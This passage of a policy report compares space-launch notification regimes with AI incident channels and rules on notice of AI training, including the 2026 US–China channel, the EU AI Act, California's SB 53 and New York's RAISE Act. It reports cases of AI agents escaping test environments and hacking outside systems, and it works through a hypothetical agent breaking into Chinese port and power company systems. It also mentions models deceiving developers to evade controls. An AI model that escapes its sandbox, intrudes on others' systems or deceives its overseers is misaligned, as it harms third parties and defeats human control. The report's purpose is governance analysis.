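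The administration shared some of this caution. Under Secretary of State Ellen Tauscher said in January 2012 that the United States would not sign the EU's draft because it was "too restrictive". Five days later Clinton announced that the United States would help develop an international code, but not one that "in any way constrains" its national security activities in space (SpacePolicyOnline, *Clinton Commits U.S. To Work on Space Code of Conduct*). A Pentagon official added that nothing in the code would stop the United States from developing, testing or deploying missile defenses.

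Despite these assurances, the House of Representatives debated a ban on using Defense Department money to carry out a code that the Senate had not ratified and no statute had authorized, according to The Space Review's *Separation of powers battle over a space code of conduct heats up*. A milder version became law in January 2013 and is reproduced in the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs*. If the United States signs such a code, the president must certify that it has no legally binding effect on American activities in space. The defense secretary, the country's top military officer and the director of national intelligence must jointly certify that the code is fair, improves national security and has no significant military impact.

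Opposition in Congress seems to have made the administration less willing to promote the code, though the president could still have signed it and American diplomats supported the EU in New York. In Arms Control Wonk's *Is Space the Final War-Fighting Frontier?* (2017), Krepon argued that the Obama administration left the code to the EU partly because it needed Republican votes for New START. European diplomats then had to persuade Russia and China without much American help.

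### Was it the content or the process?

Experts from every BRICS country except India, which had no seat in the group, had accepted the 2013 UN report. Bylica said that the EU had copied several measures from the report into its draft "almost word-for-word". The notices, annual information and visits are therefore unlikely to have caused the failure in New York.

The comparison has limits. Governments could choose from the experts' list, but under the code they would be expected to subscribe publicly, attend meetings and answer requests for consultation. Relations had also changed after Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, between the Bangkok and Luxembourg meetings, and Russia was less likely to help the EU achieve a diplomatic success the following year.

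Krepon believed that the arguments made in New York "didn't need to be persuasive, since their purpose was delay". Later events partly support this. The critics had won the argument about a UN mandate, yet Meyer found that by 2016 no government had committed to taking the code forward. In 2021, Russia and China voted against creating a UN working group on responsible behavior in space, so moving the talks into the UN was not enough to gain their support.

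The five BRICS countries probably had different reasons for signing the same statement. Russia and China had a rival treaty to protect and military programs that might have looked bad under a code. Brazil and India had complained about being excluded since at least 2012, before the text had been discussed much. A fairer process might have won over India, Brazil and South Africa and left Russia and China more isolated, but it probably wouldn't have produced a code that all the major space powers accepted.

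After the New York talks, Krepon suggested that supporters start carrying out the EU's draft while negotiations continued at the UN. The Hague Code had begun in a similar way, without China, India or Pakistan, but with both the United States and Russia. The EU did not take up the suggestion. Its 2016 Global Strategy still mentioned principles of responsible behavior that could become a voluntary code, according to PSSI, a security institute in Prague.

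### The 2019 guidelines on sustainable space activities

The UN space committee made more progress with a narrower project. Its working group on the long-term sustainability of space activities considered 28 draft guidelines, and the committee agreed on the first 12 in 2016. In June 2019 the committee adopted 21 guidelines by consensus. It had 92 member states at the time, including Russia, China, India, Brazil and the United States.

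The voluntary guidelines recommend that governments supervise their national space activities, exchange contact details and orbital data, and check for possible collisions before launch and while a satellite is in orbit. These measures cover much of the safety content of the EU's draft. The guidelines do not deal with weapons or self-defense, and they create no new office to pass on notices.

Martinez, South Africa's expert in 2013, chaired the working group. The G-77 (2019), developing countries' main negotiating group at the UN, spoke well of its work. The guidelines avoided both of the main complaints about the EU's code because a UN body negotiated them and they kept to civil matters. But the work took most of a decade, and seven of the 28 draft guidelines did not make it into the final set.

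### Pledges against destructive anti-satellite missile tests

The EU's rule against damaging satellites has survived in a much narrower form. In April 2022, five months after Russia destroyed one of its own satellites, the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly straight from the Earth to their target. That December, the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to adopt resolution 77/41, which encouraged other states to make the same pledge. By 2024 at least 37 states had done so, including all 27 EU members.

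The pledge avoids the dispute over self-defense, because a country that shoots at its own satellite in a test is not defending itself against anyone. Each government makes the pledge separately, so there was no text to negotiate and no argument over who should draft it. Other countries can also see if a government breaks it, since good tracking radar can detect the debris. But a state that has made the pledge may still build anti-satellite missiles and test them without hitting anything.

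The European Union now urges all countries to join the Hague Code, which covers launch notices. It has also welcomed the anti-satellite pledges, calling them a "concrete and measurable step forward". Of the four countries that have destroyed satellites with missiles (the United States, Russia, China and India), only the United States has made the pledge so far. Russia and China voted against the resolution, and India abstained.

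## The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a line for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Only two governments had to accept it, whereas the EU's space code needed the support of dozens. Each government stated the promise in a single sentence. By early December neither appeared to have announced that the line was working.

### From San Francisco to Beijing

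Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to official talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, called this "a modest deliverable" because the leaders had not made clear what form the talks would take or what they would cover. The two governments held their first session on May 14, 2024, in Geneva, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

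The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the United States brought technical experts to Geneva to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted Washington to lift export controls. Neither delegation had much to offer the other, because the American experts could not lift export controls and the Chinese specialists could say little about how a model behaves in tests. Biden left office eight months after the meeting, and no second round followed for two years.

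The talks restarted with President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. On May 19 China's Foreign Ministry confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). By then the United States had a more pressing reason to talk, because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale, and the Carnegie Endowment expected Chinese models to have comparable abilities soon.

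Asia Times (2026) reported that when news of the planned talks came out in July, Chinese state media and commentators questioned American motives, saying Washington wanted the talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand in AI.

### The American proposal of September 20

Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20, four days before the presidents were to meet in Washington. Afterward he told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. According to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), he said the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

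The negotiators left chip export controls out of the discussion, Stanciuc (2026) reported the next day in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. This avoided the argument that had divided the delegations in Geneva. It also made the proposal easier for Trump to support, since he had resisted calls to slow AI development. Like a launch notice, an incident alert does not limit what either country may build.

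China had not yet said whether it accepted the channel. On September 24 its commerce ministry announced only that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). On September 25 *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet that included the channel (*President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China*, 2026). China published its own list of results on September 26.

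### The two texts

The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), says the countries agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese list, in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses the same phrase, but with "AI" instead of "SI". Both texts also announce a dialogue on risks and benefits. The next exchange is to take place "by November 2026" according to the American text and "in November 2026" according to the Chinese one.

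SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Trump says the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but China's own text does not use it. The difference is harmless while both governments mean the same technology. But researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, so a government could argue that a detailed agreement on SI did not cover an accident with a less capable system.

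The texts differ more from Bessent's proposal than from each other. He had proposed a notification mechanism, whereas the two governments agreed on a communication channel. The 1987 agreement on the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers specified which messages the centers had to carry. Neither AI text specifies any, so a government could set up the channel and never send an alert without breaking its commitment. The texts also omit the national security condition, so the channel's scope depends on the meaning of "incidents".

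A shortage of time may explain some of this. People involved in the Chinese negotiations said time had been very tight and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster. That link makes the article a useful guide to what Beijing was willing to have discussed in public.

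### Did the November dialogue take place?

On November 10 Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also said they had agreed to establish a direct channel for serious incidents, which was still a plan at that point. Shi and Liu (2026) wrote in Xinhua's account of the same speech, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, that the two countries were "currently establishing" the dialogue.

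Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese account does not mention the incident channel or a session of the dialogue.

The next day Bessent presented a different result, saying the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That report does not mention the channel either. More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

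A photo caption in a November 24 Caixin commentary by Gilad Abiri still described the next dialogue as set for November. Neither government seems to have reported a separate session by early December. The presidents' own conversation may have been the promised exchange. The Korea Times had read the November date as a reference to their meeting, and the American wording allows that reading. But the presidents also had trade and Taiwan on their agenda, so they are unlikely to have settled which office answers the line at night. They were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

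### The channel in seven parts

The seven parts of a notification rule show how much the two governments have left to decide, at least in public.

| Part | What is public | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "AI incidents", or "SI incidents" in the American text; Bessent speaks of serious ones | What counts as serious |
| Content | Nothing | What an alert must state |
| Lead time | Nothing | How soon after discovering an incident a government must send the alert |
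| Channel | A direct line between the two countries | The equipment, working languages, hours and staff |
| Recipients | The other government | Which of its ministries, forces and companies get the alert next |
| Legal status | A promise in two separate public statements | Whether either government must use the line |
| Means of noticing a missing or false alert | Nothing | How a government could check an alert or discover that the other had stayed silent |

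The governments also have not said what should follow an alert. The recipient might have to acknowledge it, hold back from retaliating for some hours, or answer questions about damage. The sender might have to supply technical records. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some have compared the channel to a Cold War "red telephone", but that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other.

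The two countries may find it hardest to agree on what counts as an incident. Bessent's proposal defined an incident by its effect, a possible threat to national security. Yuyuan Tantian writes about models that escape or go out of control, which defines it by its cause. If criminals used a model to shut down a bank's payment system, that might threaten national security even though the model did what its users told it to do. A model that copied itself to an outside server and did no damage would fit only the second definition. A list of examples would probably settle more than a general definition of "serious".

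Who staffs the line also matters, because the AI talks have grown out of trade diplomacy. Bessent runs the US Treasury, and China's commerce ministry announced the September dialogue. If the line ends in an economic ministry, staff there must be able to reach network defenders at any hour, or an alert could stall as Norway's launch notice did in 1995. The two militaries are negotiating a separate memorandum on crisis communication, but the governments have not said whether an AI alert would reach military officers.

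### Incident alerts and advance notices

An incident alert and an advance notice can both stop a government from mistaking an event for an attack, but the alert is sent after something has gone wrong and the notice before a planned activity.

A government can state the date and target area of a launch exactly because it chose them, but a government reporting an AI accident may not know what the system did or whether it has stopped. If it waits until it knows, the other side may draw its own conclusion first. The first alert therefore has to be short and incomplete, with corrections to follow, much like a warning about a satellite falling out of orbit. The timing rule would then set the longest delay allowed after discovery, rather than a lead time before the event.

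Unlike a notice of a missile test, an alert about an escaped AI system also requires the sender to admit that a company or agency lost control of the system. The admission may bring lawsuits, embarrass the government and help others find the same weakness, so officials will have reasons to delay the alert.

Silence on an AI incident line would also be harder to interpret than silence in missile launch notification. Satellites would reveal an unannounced launch, but a year without AI incident reports could mean that there was no serious incident, that nobody noticed one, or that a government hid one.

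Missile and space launches happen often enough to keep the staff of a notification center in practice. Serious AI incidents will probably be rarer, so staff may handle their first real alert badly.

Advance notices and incident messages cannot replace each other. Advance notice cannot cover accidents such as India's stray missile in 2022, and China would not learn from an incident line that an American company was about to train or release a much more capable model. The September texts contain no commitment to give such notice. The exchange on testing that Bessent expects comes closest, but it would cover methods in general and would not have to include details of which models are coming or when.

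### An AI accident that looks like an attack

Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The hypothetical case below assumes that some of the hacked systems are in the other country.

On a Friday evening in California, an American company tests how well an AI agent can break into a set of practice computers. At 10:00 a.m. on Saturday, Beijing time, the agent finds a faulty connection and reaches the internet. It carries on with its task and breaks into real computers, including those of a Chinese port operator and a Chinese power company.

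By 1:00 p.m. the power company's security staff can see an intruder working from American servers, moving quickly and collecting passwords, but they do not know the intruder's purpose. An AI agent trying to finish a test may use the same methods as an intelligence service preparing to cut off electricity, just as a test missile produces the same plume as an armed one. If relations are tense, Chinese officials may assume the intruder is preparing an attack and order their own hackers to respond.

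The American company discovers the escape at 2:00 p.m., shuts the agent down ten minutes later and calls the US government. At 4:00 p.m. an American official sends a first alert to Beijing.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Event | An AI agent left a company's test environment and broke into outside systems |
| Time | 10:00 a.m. to 2:10 p.m. Beijing time, Saturday |
| Origin | A list of the internet addresses the agent used |
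| Systems known to be affected | One port operator and one power company in China, three companies in the United States |
| Status | The company has stopped the agent and is searching for copies |
| Not yet known | Whether the agent took data or left software behind |
| Next message | 8:00 p.m., with a technical contact available until then |

The Chinese security staff can compare the addresses and times with their own records and see whether the intrusion stopped at 2:10. A match would show that the sender knows about the intrusion, but not that it was an accident, since a government could send the same kind of alert to disguise an attack. But the alert gives the victims what they need to find the intruder and lock it out, which an attacker would normally want to withhold. The intrusion also hit American victims, which makes a deliberate attack on China less likely.

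The alert is more convincing because it arrives before China has complained. India, by contrast, took about two days to acknowledge its stray missile.

Several things could go wrong before 4:00 p.m. The company might not notice the escape until Monday, or its lawyers might want to investigate before telling anyone. Domestic law determines whether it has to report quickly. American intelligence officers might object to naming the power company if they were secretly watching the same network. The Chinese victims might also find the intruder first and make an accusation before the alert arrives.

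If the agent came from a Chinese company, American officials would face the same problem, and they might be hard to persuade. On November 20 Bessent said that attackers were already using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, so Beijing would have to overcome existing suspicion when it reported an accident.

### What analysts advise and doubt

Specialists in both countries mostly welcome the channel, but many want the governments to do more groundwork. In an interview published by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *围绕AI议题，中美后续沟通重点是什么？*, 2026), Sun Bingyan of China's University of International Relations said the two governments must still work out which AI incidents require prompt communication to avoid misjudgment. Sun also wanted them to separate safety risks from questions about regulating research and development, which would help keep each meeting to one subject.

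Yuyuan Tantian goes further and asks for rules on how fast to report, what information to share and what to do when a country fails to report. The last rule would make the channel stricter than the main launch agreements, the 1988 US–Soviet agreement and the Hague Code, which have no penalties. Negotiators who insisted on penalties for AI could spend years without a working channel. A deadline for the first message would be easier to agree on.

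The same article also argues that the countries need alerts to build up a record of cases and learn how the risks are changing. But useful lessons require details about how a system escaped, and two competitors accusing each other of theft or sabotage will hesitate to share them. An alert meant only to keep an incident from being misread as an attack can leave out most of those details.

The Geneva talks show why it matters whom each government sends. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the talks' poor results left even former US officials skeptical of government talks on AI. The channel needs technical staff who can judge an alert and officials with the authority to act on it. Disputes over chips may also return, even though the negotiators kept them out in September. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.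 If China wanted to protest such a step, it could easily suspend a voluntary channel.

Others doubt that anyone would answer in a crisis. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said China's defense minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. Later that year, Isaac Kardon of the Carnegie Endowment wrote that another accident like the 2001 collision between an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter would be "nearly impossible to deescalate". Both cases involved military forces near or over one country's territory, so talking about a company's runaway software may be easier. But they do show that a working phone line doesn't guarantee that the other side will talk.

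A government could also misuse the line by reporting a deliberate intrusion as an accident, or by asking probing questions about a rival's model under cover of an investigation. Lim and Kok found experts who saw room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management through agreed communication procedures, but named mistrust as an obstacle. Procedures would help if they limited the questions a recipient may ask and required the sender to include details the recipient can check for itself, such as the addresses in the invented alert.

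Kelly and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the September summit's emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Officials who already know each other are more likely to call, and to ask a question before making an accusation.

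Whether the channel should stay bilateral is less clear. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thought other countries might follow the example. China's Foreign Ministry welcomed the dialogue but said the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). An escaped agent could just as easily break into systems in India or Germany, and those governments would have no such channel to Washington or Beijing. But adding them now would mean more arguments over definitions before the United States and China had sent even a test message.

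## Rules and proposals for advance notice of AI training and deployment

The US–China incident channel is for reporting things that have already gone wrong. A government can announce a large training run beforehand only if it knows about the run, and private companies carry out most of them. A foreign ministry can announce a commercial satellite launch because the company had to apply for a license. Few governments have comparable information about AI training.

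### How laws measure a training run

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Lawmakers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that the chips perform. A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a rule applies.

A developer can estimate total training compute from the model's size and the amount of training data. Training takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

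A second estimate uses the hardware. Suppose the developer has 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second but running at 40 percent of that speed in practice. Together they perform 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, so they would pass 10²⁵ FLOP on the fifteenth day and finish the run in about 52 days.

The developer has to settle most of these figures before training starts, because it must reserve the chips, but nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. This makes compute a practical trigger for advance notice. But compute is only a rough guide to danger. Better training methods produce the same abilities with fewer operations, and a weather model can use a lot of computation without posing much risk. The EU's rules on general-purpose AI therefore exclude models that can competently do only a narrow set of tasks, however much computation went into them.

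California and New York also count the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training that rewards good answers) toward their thresholds. A company could therefore cross a threshold by continuing to train a model it already has.

### The EU's two-week rule

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. It presumes that a model is in this group once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Under *Article 52*, the developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met".

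Those last words can require developers to give notice before a model is finished. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total before a large pre-training run (the first and usually longest stage of training) and to notify the Commission if the estimate is above the threshold.

If the company in the example settles its plan on March 1 and starts training on March 8, its notice is due by March 15, a week into the run and about a week before the model passes 10²⁵ FLOP. If it settles the plan in January instead, the notice is due weeks before training begins. The rule does not guarantee any lead time because the two weeks start when the developer knows the model will pass the threshold. The 1988 missile agreement, by contrast, requires notice at least 24 hours before the launch.

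The notice has to show that the model meets the condition. The Commission asks for the estimated compute to two significant figures and an explanation of how the developer calculated it. The article does not require a start date, the location of the data center or a forecast of what the model will be able to do.

A developer may argue in its notice that its model is less capable than expected from the number. The Commission then strongly advises it to supply more information, such as forecast test scores, the model's architecture and its parameter count. The Commission will not accept good planned safeguards as a reason to exempt a capable model. The extra duties apply while it considers the argument.

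If a developer does not notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model itself and impose a fine, but only after it learns that the model exists. The Commission must also publish a list of the models it has classified, while protecting trade secrets. Article 52 does not provide for sharing a developer's notice with governments outside the EU.

### The rule in practice in 2026

The EU amended other parts of the AI Act in 2026, but the consolidated text of July 27 shows no change to Article 52. The Commission can still change the threshold without new legislation. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to spare their own companies, and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts also favored a revision.

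LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) found that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although tens of models were about to pass it. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* described the threshold that spring as "currently under review".

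Tens of short notices would not be a heavy burden for anyone. Companies have more reason to care that a model above the threshold also brings duties to assess risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. A company may therefore dispute whether it has to notify at all, whereas a government that announces a missile test takes on no further duties by doing so.

The duty to notify has applied since August 2, 2025. The Commission's AI Office spent the first year receiving information from developers and talking with them about compliance, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Since August 2, 2026, it has also been able to demand information, examine models, order a model off the market and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. It sent its first formal requests for information on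 August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission soon asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act applies in such cases.

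The Commission also has limited means of checking the information it receives. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, The Future Society and other groups complained that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. If a company reported 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that had used twice as much, it would be claiming that no duty applied, and the Commission might have no other evidence.

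### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model, but it does not have to tell the state that training has begun. Its first disclosure about the model is due at release, when it must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also include summaries of their risk assessments. Companies can publish this information on the day of release, so others may have no time to prepare.

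A company may use a model internally for months before selling access to it. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. This is the closest thing in the American laws to notice of a major internal deployment, but the assessment triggers the summary, not the deployment. A company could use a model to write much of its code for nearly three months before the state received a summary.

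Companies must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death, injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The law sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

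In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the incident. OpenAI had opposed the law but then asked the state to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Intrusions of this kind are among the events most likely to need explaining to a foreign government, but a state official relying on the reports the law requires might have had nothing to pass on.

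New York modeled its RAISE Act on California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the current version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The bill it is based on, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it can't wait to report until its own investigation ends.

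The bill also forbids a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's owners, offices and three contact people, and the company renews it every two years or when the information changes. Because it does not mention individual models, it gives officials someone to call about a training run but no notice that one is under way.

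Illinois has also enacted a law with incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends such laws as a way for governments to avoid choosing between regulating early, which may lock in bad rules, and waiting, which may leave people exposed. Companies' reports give officials evidence for better rules later. That purpose helps explain the long deadlines, since a legislature can wait three months for evidence, while officials trying to explain an intrusion to the Chinese government need it within hours.

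California may soon ask more of AI companies. On November 18, 2026, state officials recommended wider incident reporting and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they also want companies to be open about automated AI research and the state to have power to cap "recursive self-improvement", in which a model designs its own successor without human input. The state would learn about a model before release through testing during training. The legislature would have to enact these recommendations, and the announcement includes no deadlines for notice.

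### Registration in China

China's main rule depends on public use instead of compute. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion or mobilizing people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The written deadline for the algorithm filing is ten working days after the service starts, but in practice regulators have expected companies to register large public chatbots before launch.

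Companies that discover illegal content must deal with it promptly and report it. These rules mainly control what a service tells the public. They do not cover a model that a company trains and keeps for its own research, so they do not require the company to announce it, though the Chinese government may know about such projects in other ways.

| Rule | Event | What the company submits | Deadline |
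|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training passes 10²⁵ FLOP or the developer knows it will | Compute estimate and method | Two weeks |
| California SB 53 | Release of a model above 10²⁶ FLOP | Public report on the model | By the time of release |
| California SB 53 | Assessment of risk from internal use | Confidential summary | Every three months, unless the company sets another schedule |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Date, short description and reasons it qualifies | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
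| New York RAISE Act, as introduced | Critical safety incident | The same items | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| China's interim measures | Public launch of certain generative AI services | Security assessment and algorithm filing | Ten working days after launch for the filing, though in practice registration comes first |

### The American rule on planned training

The United States briefly had a national rule closer to launch notification. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government about ongoing and planned training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, the results of safety tests, and the measures protecting the finished model from theft. The threshold was 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological data. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports that would have included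 runs planned for the next six months.

The department had not completed that rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, describe the revocation as part of a turn toward removing barriers to AI development. A six-month planning period would have given the US government plenty of time to tell another government about a training run. The reports would also have revealed companies' plans to any official who read them, and those plans are more sensitive than the date of a missile test.

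As a result, the European Commission may receive formal notice of an American company's next large model before the US government does. The US government can still learn about such models through voluntary cooperation with companies. But if it had promised a rival notice of every training run above a certain size, keeping that promise would depend on companies volunteering the information.

### Proposals for notice between governments

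Most published proposals for AI messages between states concern incidents. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, writing for the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, modeled on the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. The proposed agreement would have set rules for how such systems behave near each other, but it did not call for notice of AI training.

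In 2023 Sarah Shoker, Andrew Reddie and colleagues published the proceedings of a workshop that OpenAI held with the University of California, Berkeley, on confidence-building measures. The measures they discussed included crisis hotlines, sharing information about incidents, and system cards, in which developers describe a model's abilities and limits. Neither incident reports nor system cards, which normally appear at release, would give a government notice that training was about to begin.

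Several Chinese scholars made similar suggestions around President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarizes their arguments. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned that one side could misread a malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack and called for a way to communicate about AI incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also proposed early warning and incident reporting, on condition that both sides share information. Cai said China would refuse to be "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone.

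Cai's term "early warning" could include notice before a dangerous model is released, or mean only a fast alert after something starts to go wrong. The summary specifies no trigger or deadline.

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) suggests regular meetings at which technical experts would exchange information, plans and research on assessing and reducing AI risks. Each government might also promise to contact the other between meetings about an "extraordinary or urgent development". This could include a breakthrough as well as an accident, so it is broader than an incident alert. But each government would decide for itself what was urgent, so the other could not easily complain if it wasn't told about something.

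They deliberately keep the proposal loose. They think the two countries trust each other too little to bargain over AI, and that each should share what it knows without requiring concessions in return. They reject as premature the analyst Paul Triolo's idea of a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on matters such as cyber operations and model theft. India and Pakistan's launch agreement gives some reason to question whether low trust rules out an agreement, since the two signed it with very little trust, but it did not require either country to reveal anything about a private company's plans.

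The clearest proposal for notice before training is a draft agreement published in November 2025 by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. The agreement, which the United States and China would lead, aims to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require governments to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to an international technical body before they begin, along with the training code and an estimate of the compute.

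That body could refuse permission, so the report would work more like a license application than a launch notice. A model large enough to require notice under current EU law would be at least ten times the draft's limit. A government that rejected the ban could still adopt the reporting clause for much larger training runs, but without the rest of the agreement, it would probably not give a rival's inspectors its companies' training code.

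Other lists of options omit notification. Camp and Bachman of Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, recommend talks on military AI, a leaders' summit and informal dialogues that include technical experts.

| Proposal | Trigger | Content | Lead time | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023 | AI incident, or release of a model | Incident details, or a system card | None before training | Governments, companies or the public, depending on the measure |
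| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Planned training run of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Training code and compute estimate | Before the run starts | International technical body |
| Xiao, May 2026 | AI incident | Not specified | None, since the message follows the event | The other government |
| Cai, May 2026 | AI incident or early sign of danger | Not specified | Not specified | The other government |
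| MacCarthy and Schonander, July 2026 | Regular meeting, or an urgent development | Risk assessments, test methods and safeguards | Not specified | The other government's experts |

None of these proposals uses missile launch notification to design an AI notice in detail. Puscas comes closest to borrowing from space by using the 2013 UN experts' questions, which help a negotiator judge a rule on notice but do not include one. The proposals that draw on the Cold War mostly use hotlines and the rules on incidents at sea, perhaps because accidents and military encounters are easier to picture than a misunderstanding over a training run.

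None of these rules and proposals asks governments to announce that a company has handed much of its research to AI systems or begun using a powerful new model internally. They also don't cover notice that a developer has paused training, although a rival might want to know whether the pause was real and when it would end.

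## How the missile and space cases compare and what carries over to AI

Four sets of launch notification rules were still operating in August 2026, according to nonproliferation.eu. They differ in most of the seven parts of a notification rule.

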